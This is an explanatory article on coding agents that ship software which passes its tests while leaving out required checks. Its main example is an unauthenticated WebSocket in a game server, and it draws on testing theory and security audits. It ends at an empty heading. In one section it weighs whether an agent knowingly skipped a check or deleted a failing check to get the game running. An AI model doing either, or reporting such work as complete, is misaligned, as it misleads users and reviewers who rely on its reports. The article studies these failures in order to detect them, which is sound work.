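# Coding agents that skip hard requirements while their tests pass

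## Coding agents, test suites and WebSocket connections

A multiplayer game server checks a login token, a string that proves who the user is, on every ordinary web request. But it accepts WebSocket connections, the lasting two-way links that carry players' moves, from anyone, even without a token. The game still runs and passes its tests, so it looks finished.

An audit of applications built by coding agents found this gap, which is the standard example of a wider problem. A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands and tests. Agents sometimes deliver software that runs and passes its tests but lacks a required behaviour or check. Such a gap is an omission, whatever its cause. Often the missing piece is a security check, and an honest user would not notice its absence because the check only has a visible effect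 when someone without permission tries to get in.

### When an agent stops

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a few facts about the machine. The model then produces either a tool call, such as a command that lists files or runs the tests, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. They end when the model writes a message instead, typically a short account of what it has done, and control returns to the user.

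That basic loop doesn't compare the closing message with the request. The work counts as complete once the model writes a closing message, so what leads the model to write one matters a great deal.

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, says that the agent stops when the work looks done. It therefore advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite, so that the agent can work, run the check, read the result and try again until the check passes. For a stricter check, users can have a script block the agent from ending its turn while tests fail, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. They can also have a second model judge whether the agent has met a goal they set each time it tries to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the number of tests passed as an example of an effective goal.

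This is reasonable advice, since an agent with no check to run must rely on its own impression of whether the work is done. But it also makes passing the test suite the working definition of "done". If no test tries to connect without a token, the suite can pass whether or not the server rejects such connections.

### From a passing suite to merged code

Projects often use the test suite again after the agent has stopped, to help decide whether to accept its change. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, an agent or a person proposes a change as a pull request, which the project then merges or rejects. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require certain automated checks to succeed (a skipped check also satisfies the rule), require approval from reviewers, and have the site merge the change automatically once all conditions are met. These settings are optional,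 so a project that requires checks but not approval will accept a change based on the checks alone.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71% of them. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, though this may partly reflect harder tasks. The team also sorted 562 rejected pull requests by the reason for rejection. The reason was a failed build or test in 99 of them, and a reviewer had flagged missing or insufficient work in only 15. That low number could mean that agents seldom leave work out or that reviewers seldom notice when they do, and a sample of rejections can't show which.

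Using the same collection, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of the agents' pull requests received no review, and that most of the reviewed ones had only AI reviewers. By their counts, a human helped review roughly one in six of all the agents' pull requests. But in repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests, the agents' were less likely to go unreviewed (29%, compared with 35% of the humans').

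Other samples give quite different rates. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories for AI research and development, where someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. These figures support the conclusion that a sizeable share of agents' changes is merged without any recorded human review, so those changes depend mostly on automated checks. They are weak evidence that projects accept agents' code more readily than people's code.

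Even a recorded approval may come from an agent. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined the records of a London fintech startup where Manji was one of three engineers. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch had an approval from an account other than the code author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent session using the technical lead's account. Most of the approval commands from that account ran a script that required only that every check had passed, although the session's routine had the model review the code first. The case shows how passing tests can lead to an approval that is recorded as a second person's, though it covers only one small company, and Manji directed the agents.

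### How a WebSocket connection opens

An ordinary web exchange is short: the browser sends a request, the server answers, and the matter is closed. A game needs the server to send news at any moment, and browser games once had to poll for it with request after request. Fette and Melnikov (2011), in *The WebSocket Protocol*, set the standard that replaced this workaround. Engineers usually cite it as RFC 6455. The connection opens with a handshake:

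1. The browser sends an ordinary web request with extra header lines (headers are labelled fields at the top of a request). One header asks for an upgrade to the WebSocket protocol. Another holds a random key. The `Origin` header gives the site whose script is opening the connection, and the browser may attach cookies as it would to any request.
2. The server can refuse with a normal web error. If it accepts, it appends a fixed string to the key, computes a hash of the result and returns the hash with status code 101, "Switching Protocols".
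3. The browser compares the hash with the value it expects and drops the attempt if they differ.
4. From then on the rules of ordinary web requests no longer apply. Either side can send messages whenever it likes, until one of them closes the connection.

The key and the hash prove to the browser that the server has read a WebSocket handshake. They don't identify the user, so they can't serve as a login.

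In section 10.5 of the WebSocket standard, Fette and Melnikov write that the protocol "doesn't prescribe any particular way that servers can authenticate clients" during the handshake. A server may use any method available to an ordinary web server, such as cookies, HTTP authentication or TLS authentication (in which the client presents a certificate). A server that authenticates nobody therefore conforms to the standard. OWASP's *Testing WebSockets (OTG CLIENT 005)*, part of a widely used security testing guide, likewise states that WebSockets do not handle authentication and tells testers to run the normal authentication tests. In *Authentication*, the maintainers of the Python library websockets quote section 10.5 and add that none of its three mechanisms works well in practice.

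### Why the login check does not carry over

Authentication means establishing who is calling, and authorization means deciding what that caller may do. For ordinary requests, the browser code often puts a token in the `Authorization` header, and the server checks it every time. A developer or agent who has built this for the game's ordinary routes cannot simply extend it to the WebSocket.

One obstacle is that browser code cannot add a header when it opens a WebSocket. It can supply only an address and an optional list of subprotocols, as the guide *WebSocket Authentication* explains. In August 2013 a developer asked on the World Wide Web Consortium's bug tracker for a way to send the same token header on a WebSocket as on other requests (W3C, 2013). Programs outside the browser do not have this restriction, so a test client written in Python could pass by logging in with a header even though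 a real player's browser could not log in that way.

On the server, login checks may not cover WebSocket connections. These checks are often in middleware, the code that a web server runs on each request before the request reaches its handler. Node.js, a common platform for JavaScript servers, delivers the upgrade request as a separate event, and the sample code in *WebSocket Authentication* puts its token check in a handler for that event. Middleware attached to the ordinary routes may never run on the upgrade. Frameworks differ, so the only safe course is to check, preferably by trying to connect without a token. If the middleware doesn't run, the login check is an unconnected control, which means that it exists in the code and works but doesn't cover the place that needs it.

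The remaining difficulty is that a player's access can expire or be revoked while a WebSocket is open. The server checks the token on every ordinary request, so an expired token stops working at the next request. A WebSocket may stay open for hours after a single check, even if its token was good for only fifteen minutes or a moderator has since banned the player. The client can send a fresh token over the open connection or reconnect with a new one, and the server can check permissions on each message. The server needs this per-message check, called authorization, even when the handshake is sound, because a logged-in player could otherwise send moves on behalf of somebody else.

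### The usual solutions and their costs

Using the site's login cookie takes the least work, because the browser attaches it to the handshake automatically and the server looks up the session as it would for any page. But the browser may also attach the cookie when a script on a hostile page opens the connection, which lets the script exchange messages with the server as the logged-in victim. Schneider (2013) described this attack in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)*, and the weakness now has its own entry, CWE-1385, in the standard catalogue of software flaws. The server can block the attack by checking the `Origin` header against a list of allowed sites and refusing connections from any others. The browser also may not send the cookie if the WebSocket server is on a different domain from the site.

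A server that checks the origin still needs to require a login. Fette and Melnikov point out that a program outside a browser can send any origin. A server that checks only the origin turns away hostile web pages but admits anyone with a short script, so its partial protection is easy to mistake for complete protection.

A token in the URL lets the server reject an unauthorized client during the handshake, before the WebSocket connection opens, with almost no overhead. But URLs can end up in server logs, proxy logs and browser history. *WebSocket Authentication* therefore recommends tokens that last five to fifteen minutes, so the application also needs a way to issue them.

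The client can instead open the connection without a token and send the token as its first message. This keeps the token out of addresses and logs, but the server must hold connections from callers it has not identified, and an attacker can open thousands. The guide's sample code closes any connection that has not logged in within five seconds, and the guide also recommends limiting connections per network address. The server must also reject all other messages until the login succeeds. If an agent writes the login message but omits this check, honest players will see no difference, because their browsers always log in first. OpenReplay's *WebSocket Authentication Explained* lists another method, which is to send a credential in the subprotocol field.

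A competent web developer could do any of this in an afternoon. However, it requires a decision first and then extra work on both the client and the server, and the game plays just as well without it.

### Stated and implied requirements

If the user wrote that only logged-in players may join a game, authentication on the WebSocket is a stated requirement, and an agent that omits it has not done what the user asked. If the user asked only for a multiplayer game with accounts and private matches, authentication is an implied requirement, which a competent engineer would add without being asked. Omitting it is still a defect, but a different one from ignoring an instruction, and people can disagree about how much an agent should add unasked. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to be specific, because Claude "can infer intent, but it can't read your mind".

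Some requests are ambiguous. A specification may call for authentication on "all endpoints" without mentioning WebSockets, though most engineers would read it as including them. An agent that protected only the ordinary routes could pass a casual inspection, but it would have missed a requirement that the user, on a fair reading, had stated.

### Four explanations for the same gap

An auditor who finds the open connection has at least four possible explanations for it. The table describes how each might have happened in the game and what kind of evidence would point to it.

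| Explanation | How it might have happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never considered the requirement | It protected the ordinary routes, wrote the WebSocket code later and did not return to the login | No mention of the question anywhere in the session |
| It tried and failed | It added a header check, the browser could not connect, and it removed the check to get the game running | Edits that add the check and then take it out |
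| It did part of the work | It wrote a function that validates tokens and never called it on the upgrade | A working function that nothing calls |
| It knowingly left the check out | It recognised the need and decided to finish without it | Reasoning or a message that names the check and the decision to skip it |

The explanations can be hard to tell apart. A half-built check may be left over from a failed attempt, or the agent may have meant to finish it later. The agent may also have forgotten the requirement. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program condenses a long session into a summary when the model's working space fills up, and that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An agent could read a requirement, plan for it, lose it in the summary and finish as if the user had never mentioned it.

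Finished code rarely shows whether the agent overlooked the login check, gave up on it or chose to skip it. A handler that accepts every connection looks the same in all three cases. An uncalled function or a "to do" comment shows that somebody had the check in mind, but not why the work stopped. This matters because a reminder in the prompt might fix an oversight but do nothing for an agent that could not get the check to work.

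The session record is better evidence, if it survives. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine. Manji reports that the program deletes these files after about 30 days, so an auditor who arrives later may have only the code and its change history. The record may also be incomplete. In the Codex data that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning appears only as a short summary, and the rest is encrypted. A line where the agent decides to skip WebSocket login for now would be strong evidence of a deliberate choice. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence of an oversight, because a model can take something into account without writing it down.

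## Why a passing test suite can miss an absent check

Every test can pass even when an agent leaves the WebSocket open, whatever the cause, because the tests catch the problem only if they use inputs that expose it. The same is true of code that people write.

### Two servers that pass the same tests

Compare two versions of the game server. Program A, the guarded server, checks the caller's token before it lets a WebSocket connection join a match. Program B, the open server, lets every connection join. In pseudocode, their handlers look like this:

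```
GUARDED SERVER (A)
when a WebSocket connection asks to join a match:
    player = check_token(connection.token)
    if there is no player, or the player is not in the match:
        refuse the connection and stop
    add the connection to the match

OPEN SERVER (B)
when a WebSocket connection asks to join a match:
    add the connection to the match
```

A test compares the response to an input with an expected result, so it can distinguish the two servers only if they respond differently to that input. Both servers admit a player who has a valid token and a place in the match, so a test that connects as that player passes on both. Adding a hundred similar tests with other players and matches doesn't help, and neither does checking the results more strictly, because both servers respond the same way in all of these tests.

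Let A(x) and B(x) be the servers' responses to an input x, and let D be the set of inputs for which A(x) ≠ B(x). If a suite contains no input from D, it produces the same results on both servers. Here D contains only connections that the guarded server would refuse. This follows the standard definition in the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), where a test distinguishes a program from an altered copy when the two produce different results for it. The test must also check that result. A test that connects without a token but never checks whether the connection succeeded will pass on both servers.

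Adding tests usually raises confidence because each new test has some chance of finding a fault. If 1% of a tester's sampled connections lack a valid token, the chance that 300 independent samples include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But if the tester imitates only honest players with valid tokens, that share is zero, and no number of samples will reveal that the socket doesn't check tokens. Sampling from expected use is a recognised method, described in the survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997). It is a sensible way to find the faults that ordinary players will meet, but it leaves out attackers.

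*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) applies similar reasoning to coding agents. The programs that pass a given set of visible tests far outnumber the correct programs, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. An agent that stops when the suite passes can stop with any of those programs, including the open server.

### A worked example with 28 cases

This is a constructed example, not a real application. The game server has seven entry points: six ordinary routes (profile, friends, match list, match details, invitations and purchase history) and the WebSocket for live play. Four kinds of caller may try each one:

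- a caller with no token
- a caller with an expired token
- another user, who has logged in properly but asks for something that belongs to someone else
- the rightful user

Seven entry points and four callers make 28 cases. The server should accept the rightful user in 7 of them and refuse the caller in the other 21. In this example, the agent has protected the six ordinary routes correctly but left the WebSocket open. It first writes tests of successful use for all seven entry points, then adds negative tests, which check that the software refuses what it should, for only the six routes. The table shows which tests cover which cases.

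| Entry point | No token | Expired token | Another user | Rightful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary routes | 6 cases, negative tests | 6 cases, negative tests | 6 cases, negative tests | 6 cases, tests of successful use |
| One WebSocket | 1 case, no test | 1 case, no test | 1 case, no test | 1 case, test of successful use |

The tests of successful use cover the right-hand column, which is 7 of the 28 cases, and they would pass even if the server checked no tokens. Adding the negative tests for the routes brings coverage to 25 cases, or 89%. The suite then gives good evidence about the routes, and a reviewer who skims the test file will find plenty of tests for bad tokens. However, the guarded and open servers differ on exactly the three untested cases, so the suite passes on both.

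Each untested refusal may be present or missing. The 7 tests of successful use leave 21 refusals untested, so a server could pass with any of 2^21 (about 2.1 million) combinations of present and missing refusals, only one of which is correct. Most of these combinations are unlikely in practice because the routes usually share a login check. The 25 tests leave three refusals untested, which reduces the number of passing combinations to 2^3, or eight.

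The test that exposes the open socket is short:

```
test "a caller without a token cannot join a match":
    try to open a WebSocket to match 42 with no token
    expect the server to refuse the connection
```

This test passes on the guarded server and fails on the open one. If the client instead sends the token in its first message, the test has to check that the server sends no game data before login and closes the connection if no login arrives.

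Adding this test reduces the remaining combinations from eight to four. It would not catch a server that accepts expired tokens, or one that checks that a token is genuine but not that its owner belongs in the match. Catching those faults requires the other two WebSocket cases. The tests of successful use are still necessary, because a server that refuses everybody passes all 21 negative tests.

### Refusals for the wrong reason

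A negative test can pass even though the check is missing, if the connection fails for another reason. For example, a server that checks only the `Origin` header refuses a test client that sends neither an origin nor a token, so the test passes even though a script with an allowed origin would be able to connect without a token. A mistyped address also makes the connection fail. The test should therefore match a successful connection in every respect except the token.

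Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, document this kind of masking. They wrote eleven checks for the part of a chat interface that rebuilds a conversation from incoming events. A correct version passed all eleven, and a version with every planned defect failed eight, so the suite was good by the usual standard. Then they removed only the guard that discards repeated events, and this version passed all eleven checks, including the two that deal with repeated events. The repeated events in the tests carried sequence numbers, so a separate guard on ordering rejected them first. Even without that guard, the repeats would have changed nothing visible, because each one overwrote a message with an identical copy. Xu and Tao needed a new input that avoided both effects to expose the missing guard.

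### Line coverage and branch coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) explains that it describes only how the tests exercised existing code, so it can't show that necessary code is missing. In the post's example, a function can return success, a recoverable error or a fatal error. The calling code handles the fatal error but wrongly treats the recoverable error as success. Tests for success and the fatal error run every line, so coverage is 100%. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it would look redundant because it wouldn't increase coverage.

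Of the two game servers, the open one scores higher on line coverage. A test that connects as the rightful player runs the only line in the open server's handler, for a score of 100%. The same test runs three of the four lines in the guarded server's handler, or 75%, because it never triggers the refusal. An agent working towards a coverage target might have to write a negative test for the guarded server, but it would need no further test to meet any target for the open one.

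Branch coverage is stricter because it requires the tests to take both outcomes of every decision in the code, and it catches some omissions. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) describes a program that decodes text from web forms, with the line that copies ordinary characters removed. A test suite without any ordinary characters can run every remaining line, but it takes only seven of the eight branches. The untaken branch gives the tester a reason to try an ordinary character, which exposes the fault.

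This works because the code still contains the decision and lacks only its consequence. The open server's WebSocket handler contains no decision about tokens, so there is no untaken branch to notice. The chapter calls such omissions "missing path faults". A suite built only to cover the program's structure will not explicitly include tests for them, because no part of that structure corresponds to the missing feature.

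Coverage is more useful when a check exists but never runs. In 2014 Apple fixed a bug in which a duplicated line, `goto fail`, made its software skip a signature check when it opened a secure connection. The blog post *Learning from Apple's #gotofail Security Bug* discusses coverage as an indicator for this kind of problem. It also cites a simpler test by the engineer Adam Langley, who set up a website that would load only if the software had the bug. This negative test exercised the whole system and didn't require access to the code.

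A coverage report doesn't always reveal an unconnected control. If nothing calls a token-checking function, the report shows that its code never ran. In the game, though, the ordinary routes call the function, so the tests of those routes run its lines. The report then marks the function as fully covered, even though it never checks WebSocket connections.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects changes to a program. A tool makes one small change, such as deleting a statement or replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the tests. Testers call the altered program a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, which means the suite does not detect that change.

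Checking whether tests fail when the code is changed is a much more demanding measure than coverage. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) forced decisions in the code of eleven open-source Java projects to go the other way. For 18% of the outcomes that the tests covered, this made no test fail. They also examined mutants, which are small deliberate changes to the code, that had survived conventional mutation testing. In 53% of these, no existing test input made the change take effect, so stronger checks on the same inputs could not have caught them.

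Mutation testing can reveal that a check is untested, but not that it is missing. On the guarded server, the tool would delete the refusal, making the server behave like the open one. The tests of successful use would still pass, so the tool would report the surviving mutant. The open server has no refusal to delete. The tool can delete the line that adds a connection to the match, but the test of successful play then fails, so the handler gets a perfect mutation score even though it lacks the check.

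Mutation testing is usually defended on the grounds that small artificial faults stand in for larger real ones. *Fault-Based Testing* explains that this assumes the program differs from a correct version by only a small change in its text, and that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. A missing login step fits the first assumption poorly when the repair needs new code on both the client and the server. It also casts doubt on the second, since tests of successful use can catch every simple fault in the handler of a server that has no login and still miss that the login is absent. The chapter's sample list of changes for C includes deleting a statement, but nothing that would add a missing permission check.

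The best evidence on real faults comes from Google. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that the company's developers had fixed. For 70% of them, mutation testing of the faulty code would have reported a mutant that the existing tests missed and the tests added with the fix caught. This is a strong result for the method, and some of those bugs may have been omissions.

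For the remaining 30%, no mutant matched the bug. The team inspected 50 of these bugs and found no obvious kind of mutation for 23 of them. They conclude that mutation testing helps to assess whether developers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm. The open server has the second kind of problem, because its handler does exactly what its one line specifies.

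### Tests that replace the login check

Developers often replace the login check with a stand-in, called a mock or stub, during tests. The stand-in returns the same test player every time, so they can test the rules of the game without creating accounts and tokens. This is reasonable, but it means the suite provides no evidence about login.

If a stand-in for `check_token` always returns Alice, the server treats every caller as Alice, including one with no token, an expired token or somebody else's token. The four kinds of caller become one, so the 28 cases become 7. In a match where Alice is a player, the guarded server then accepts every WebSocket connection, just as the open server does, because the stand-in has removed the only difference between them.

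Some stand-ins also record whether the program called them. A test that opens the WebSocket and expects such a call would fail on the open server, so stand-ins can help find a check that the server never calls. But the same test would pass on a server that calls the check and ignores the answer. At least some tests therefore need to use the real login check and try to get past it.

### What a complete list would catch

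Coverage and mutation testing both start from the program, so they have trouble detecting what is missing from it. Tests can also start from the specification. Zhu and colleagues distinguish measures of whether tests exercise the program thoroughly from measures of whether they exercise every identified feature of the specification, and report wide agreement that testers should use both sources. One reason not to rely on the specification alone, according to *Structural Testing*, is that it may leave out implementation details, such as how a table handles two entries that land in the same slot.

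For the game, a short loop can generate the tests:

```
for each entry point, including the WebSocket:
    for each caller in (no token, expired token, another user, rightful user):
        try to use the entry point as that caller
        expect success for the rightful user and refusal for the others
```

The loop produces all 28 cases, and the open server fails three of them. So testing can find an absent check if the suite contains the right cases. Sion and April sketch a similar list for a service where users may read only their own documents. The service must return nothing to a caller who has not logged in, reject expired tokens, and never return another user's document, whether through a direct request, a list, a search, pagination or an export.

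Some experimental evidence supports working from a list. After repairing their suite, Xu and Tao tried it on ten new faults that an outside reader had specified without seeing the test inputs. It caught five. It missed three because no input made the faulty code behave differently, and two because the effects never reached anything the checks could observe. Xu and Tao then listed seven ways in which inputs could differ and added one input for each way the suite had not covered. They left the existing checks unchanged, and the enlarged suite caught all five missed faults. Because they reused the same ten faults, this is good evidence that the additions worked, but it doesn't show how well the suite would catch new faults.

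A test suite that covered every case would in principle reveal an absent check. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if they meet the paper's definitions of reliability and validity. It is hard to know when tests meet them, and Zhu and colleagues note that researchers soon found that no computable rule for choosing tests satisfies both requirements in general.

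The 28 cases fully cover who may use each entry point, but they don't include a token that expires during a match or a logged-in player who sends a move on someone else's behalf. Treating "send a move" as an eighth entry point would add four cases. If the tester takes the entry points from a table of the ordinary web routes, the loop will skip the WebSocket, and every test it generates can still pass.

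How easily a tester can think of the missing test case depends on where the omission began. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in the code, the design and the requirements. If the specification restricts matches to logged-in players and only the code lacks the check, a tester who works from the specification can find the fault. If the design describes login for web routes but not for the WebSocket, or if nobody wrote down a login requirement at all, the tester has to supply the missing case from experience. An agent that overlooked the requirement while writing the server may overlook it again while writing the tests, especially since agents rarely test what a function should not do (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, *SWE Atlas*, 2026).

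## Applications built by agents and then audited

Outside audits of finished applications don't depend on the agent's own tests. Since December 2025, several security companies and a few independent researchers have had agents build whole applications and then looked for ways to misuse them.

### Three racing games

The game with the open WebSocket comes from an audit by DryRun Security (2026), a company that sells code-scanning software. Three agents each built two applications: a web app for tracking a family's allergies and contacts, and a multiplayer browser racing game. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* identifies the agents as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT 5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked from realistic product specifications with no security guidance, adding one feature per pull request. DryRun scanned each pull request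 when it was submitted, and scanned the whole codebase before the first feature and after the last.

The 38 scans reported 143 issues in total, and 26 of the 30 pull requests introduced at least one vulnerability. The total may count a long-lived flaw more than once, so the final scans are easier to interpret. The game began with no issues and ended with eight in Claude's version, seven in Gemini's and six in Codex's. The web app began with nine and ended with 13 in Claude's version, 11 in Gemini's and eight in Codex's.

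In all three games, the agent had written working login middleware for ordinary requests but had not connected it to the handler for WebSocket upgrades. Rate limiting had a similar gap. A rate limiter caps how often a caller can do something, such as guess a password. Every codebase defined one, and no agent attached it to the application. This constructed sketch shows both gaps:

```
login_limiter = allow 5 login attempts per minute from each address

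on an ordinary web request:
    check_token, then run the route's handler

on a WebSocket upgrade:
    accept the connection
```

Nothing in the program applies `login_limiter`, and the upgrade handler never calls `check_token`. A reviewer who searches the code for a rate limiter and a login check will still find both of these unconnected controls.

Connecting the login check would not have fully secured the games. All three had a hardcoded fallback secret for signing login tokens. If the operator doesn't set a proper secret, anyone who knows the fallback can forge a valid token. The servers also accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's browser without checking them. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from design choices in one pull request, which added player login and saved games.

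Three games are a small sample. Even if only half of such builds had an open WebSocket, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three independent builds all had one. These builds also shared a specification, so its wording or the order of its features could have led all three agents to the same gap. DryRun's own product detected the issues, and no human team built the same game for comparison. The published findings show that agents left the WebSocket open, but they do not cover test suites, so they do not show whether the agents' tests passed.

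The cause is also uncertain. Agents from three companies left the same gap, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it. Something about the task, such as the separate handling of upgrades, is a more plausible cause.

### Unconnected checks in repairs

Language models can leave the same kind of gap when the whole task is to add a check. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) benchmarks models on repairing known access-control flaws in existing software. One patch added a function to validate changes to a memo, but the vulnerable handler never called it. The task was to fix access control, so a lack of security guidance can't explain the omission.

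Another patch, which DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote for the medical records system OpenEMR, did connect its check, so a page that produces patient reports now tested whether the user had a particular permission. However, the front-office and accounting groups already had that permission, and the full repair also required removing it from them. The benchmark had shown the model only part of the source code, so the model could not explore how OpenEMR assigns permissions. This case is therefore weak evidence of what an agent with the full repository would do, but it shows that a connected check can still fail because of settings stored elsewhere.

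### Fifteen applications from neutral prompts

Tenzai, another security company, tested more agents on more applications in December 2025. Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each built a shop, a forum and a file server from identical prompts. The prompts specified the required functions and technologies but gave no security guidelines. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, while Tenzai's abstract for a later talk, on the AppSec Day Israel (2026) website, gives 70. Tenzai used three static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, and two AI agents that attacked the running applications. People then verified every finding, which makes this count more dependable than raw scanner output.

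None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker's input run as a database command, or an exploitable cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker's text run as code in another user's browser. The agents consistently kept input separate from the command in database queries. They were less careful about cross-site scripting and often left input uncleaned, but the frameworks they used for the web pages made it harmless. Tenzai concluded that agents do well against types of flaws that have a well-defined, built-in protection.

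Authorization went worse. The agents handled basic rules reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts gave clear and detailed guidance. @IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026), a Japanese account of Tenzai's blog post, describes two examples:

- In Codex's shop, the server checked that a shopper who asked for an order owned it. It skipped the check for every other role, so a seller could read any order in the system.
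- In an application by Claude Code, a deletion endpoint checked ownership if the caller had logged in. If the caller had not logged in, it skipped the check and carried out the deletion.

In both cases the check was connected and worked for the most obvious caller. A negative test with one shopper requesting another's order would have passed on Codex's shop, but only a test with a seller's account would have exposed the flaw. These failures are the strongest sign in Tenzai's study that agents miss requirements the user has stated. But the talk abstract gives neither the wording of the rules nor a count of authorization failures, so the only evidence for the trend from simple to complex rules is Tenzai's description.

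The agents also left out safeguards that the prompts had not mentioned. Four of the five let customers order negative quantities, and three let sellers list products at negative prices. All five built a link preview that would fetch any address a user supplied. An attacker can use this to make the server send requests to machines that the attacker can't reach directly, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The fix depends on which addresses the application has good reason to fetch, so no framework can supply a universal rule.

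Tenzai was most concerned about missing standard defences, which it said the agents "didn't even try" to add in almost all cases. None of the 15 applications had adequate protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. None set the usual security headers, which tell browsers to block certain attacks. Fourteen had no limit on login attempts, and an attacker could easily bypass the limit in the other by changing a request header.

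Codex, Cursor and Replit had 13 vulnerabilities each and Claude Code had 16, but these totals don't support a ranking because each agent built each application only once. Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin that the comparison had no real winner (*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

### Separating what was requested from what was not

Most audits count a vulnerability the same way whether the agent broke an instruction or left out a protection nobody requested. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) scored the two separately, using 33 scripted tests with fixed conditions for passing. Twenty-five tests covered requirements stated in the prompts, such as refusing a request without a token. The other eight covered unrequested protections, such as slowing down a caller after 20 failed logins.

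Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each built a web application over six prompts, which added accounts, file uploads, search, administration, signed messages from an outside service and production settings. Each agent did this three times with each of two web frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js, for 12 sessions in all.

| Agent and framework | Stated requirements met, average | Range over three sessions |
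|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, FastAPI | 96% | 96% each time |
| Codex, FastAPI | 92% | 92% each time |
| Claude Code, Next.js | 73% | 60–92% |
| Codex, Next.js | 75% | 56–88% |

All six FastAPI applications passed the functional check, and each met at least 23 of the 25 stated requirements. All six Next.js applications failed the functional check, so a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong, but not necessarily which security requirements were missing.

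The framework made a large difference. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the gap between FastAPI and Next.js to six tests that FastAPI's standard components handle. They attribute the rest to weaker code that the agents wrote without that help. For example, the prompt told the agents to accept only `.csv` and `.json` files. On FastAPI, both agents validated uploads, but on Next.js, Claude's application accepted `.exe` files in two of three sessions. The agent and the instruction were the same, which suggests that part of an agent's apparent competence at security comes from the framework.

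On the eight unrequested protections, Claude Code scored 42% and Codex 40%. Every session produced an application that handled negative page numbers, blocked access to files outside the upload folder and avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts. No session added login rate limiting or any of the three security headers tested, and only three produced an application that rejected the password "a".

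Some of the missing protections may not count as defects. In slides about the study, Amplifying, which published it, points out that production sites often limit requests at an outside gateway. A missing limiter in the application is harmless if the gateway has one. This defense is weaker for the DryRun games, where the agents had written limiters that protected nothing.

### Small builds and a large rewrite

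If agents have trouble with rules that span an application, larger applications should have more access-control flaws. The main evidence comes from *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, by the security company Theori (2026). Five Anthropic and OpenAI models built 27 small applications. Some were URL shorteners built from a careful specification, and others were message boards built from a casual request for "a simple board". The 28th application was Gnuboard, a large content management system. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, Theori moved this older program to a modern architecture and asked AI to harden it against attack.

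Theori's scanner produced 8,827 raw detections. Removing duplicates reduced these to 513, and checking reduced them to 434. Authorization flaws made up 22 of the 196 findings in the small applications (11%) and 66 of the 238 in the large one (28%).

The small applications usually got simple ownership rules right, such as preventing one user from editing another's post. The large application had trouble with finer distinctions. For example, someone who managed one board could edit a board they did not manage. Theori hypothesizes that this is because an ownership check is easy to write in one place, while a rule covering hundreds of endpoints leaves more chances to miss one.

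The rise in the authorization share from 11% to 28% partly reflects how many other flaws the scanner reported, because both figures are shares of all findings. The small applications had 71 findings about overload, such as missing rate limits, while the large one had 22. Without those findings, the authorization share still rises but does not double, going from 18% (22 of 125) in the small applications to 31% (66 of 216) in the large one.

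The shares also don't measure how likely an agent is to miss a particular check. The large application had 66 gaps, compared with 22 across 27 smaller ones, but it also had many more places that needed a check. Theori didn't divide the missing checks by the required ones, so its counts don't show whether agents become less reliable as software grows. There was also only one large application, and unlike the smaller ones, it was a rewrite of older code with instructions to harden it.

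The descriptions of how Theori confirmed its findings conflict. The download page for *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes every finding as proven exploitable, and the methodology describes a demonstration attack for each one kept. But the caveats describe the findings as "not exploit-proven" and based on a skeptical reading of the code. The 434 findings are best understood as flaws that Theori confirmed in the source code, not as successful attacks.

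### Whether agents skip what is hard

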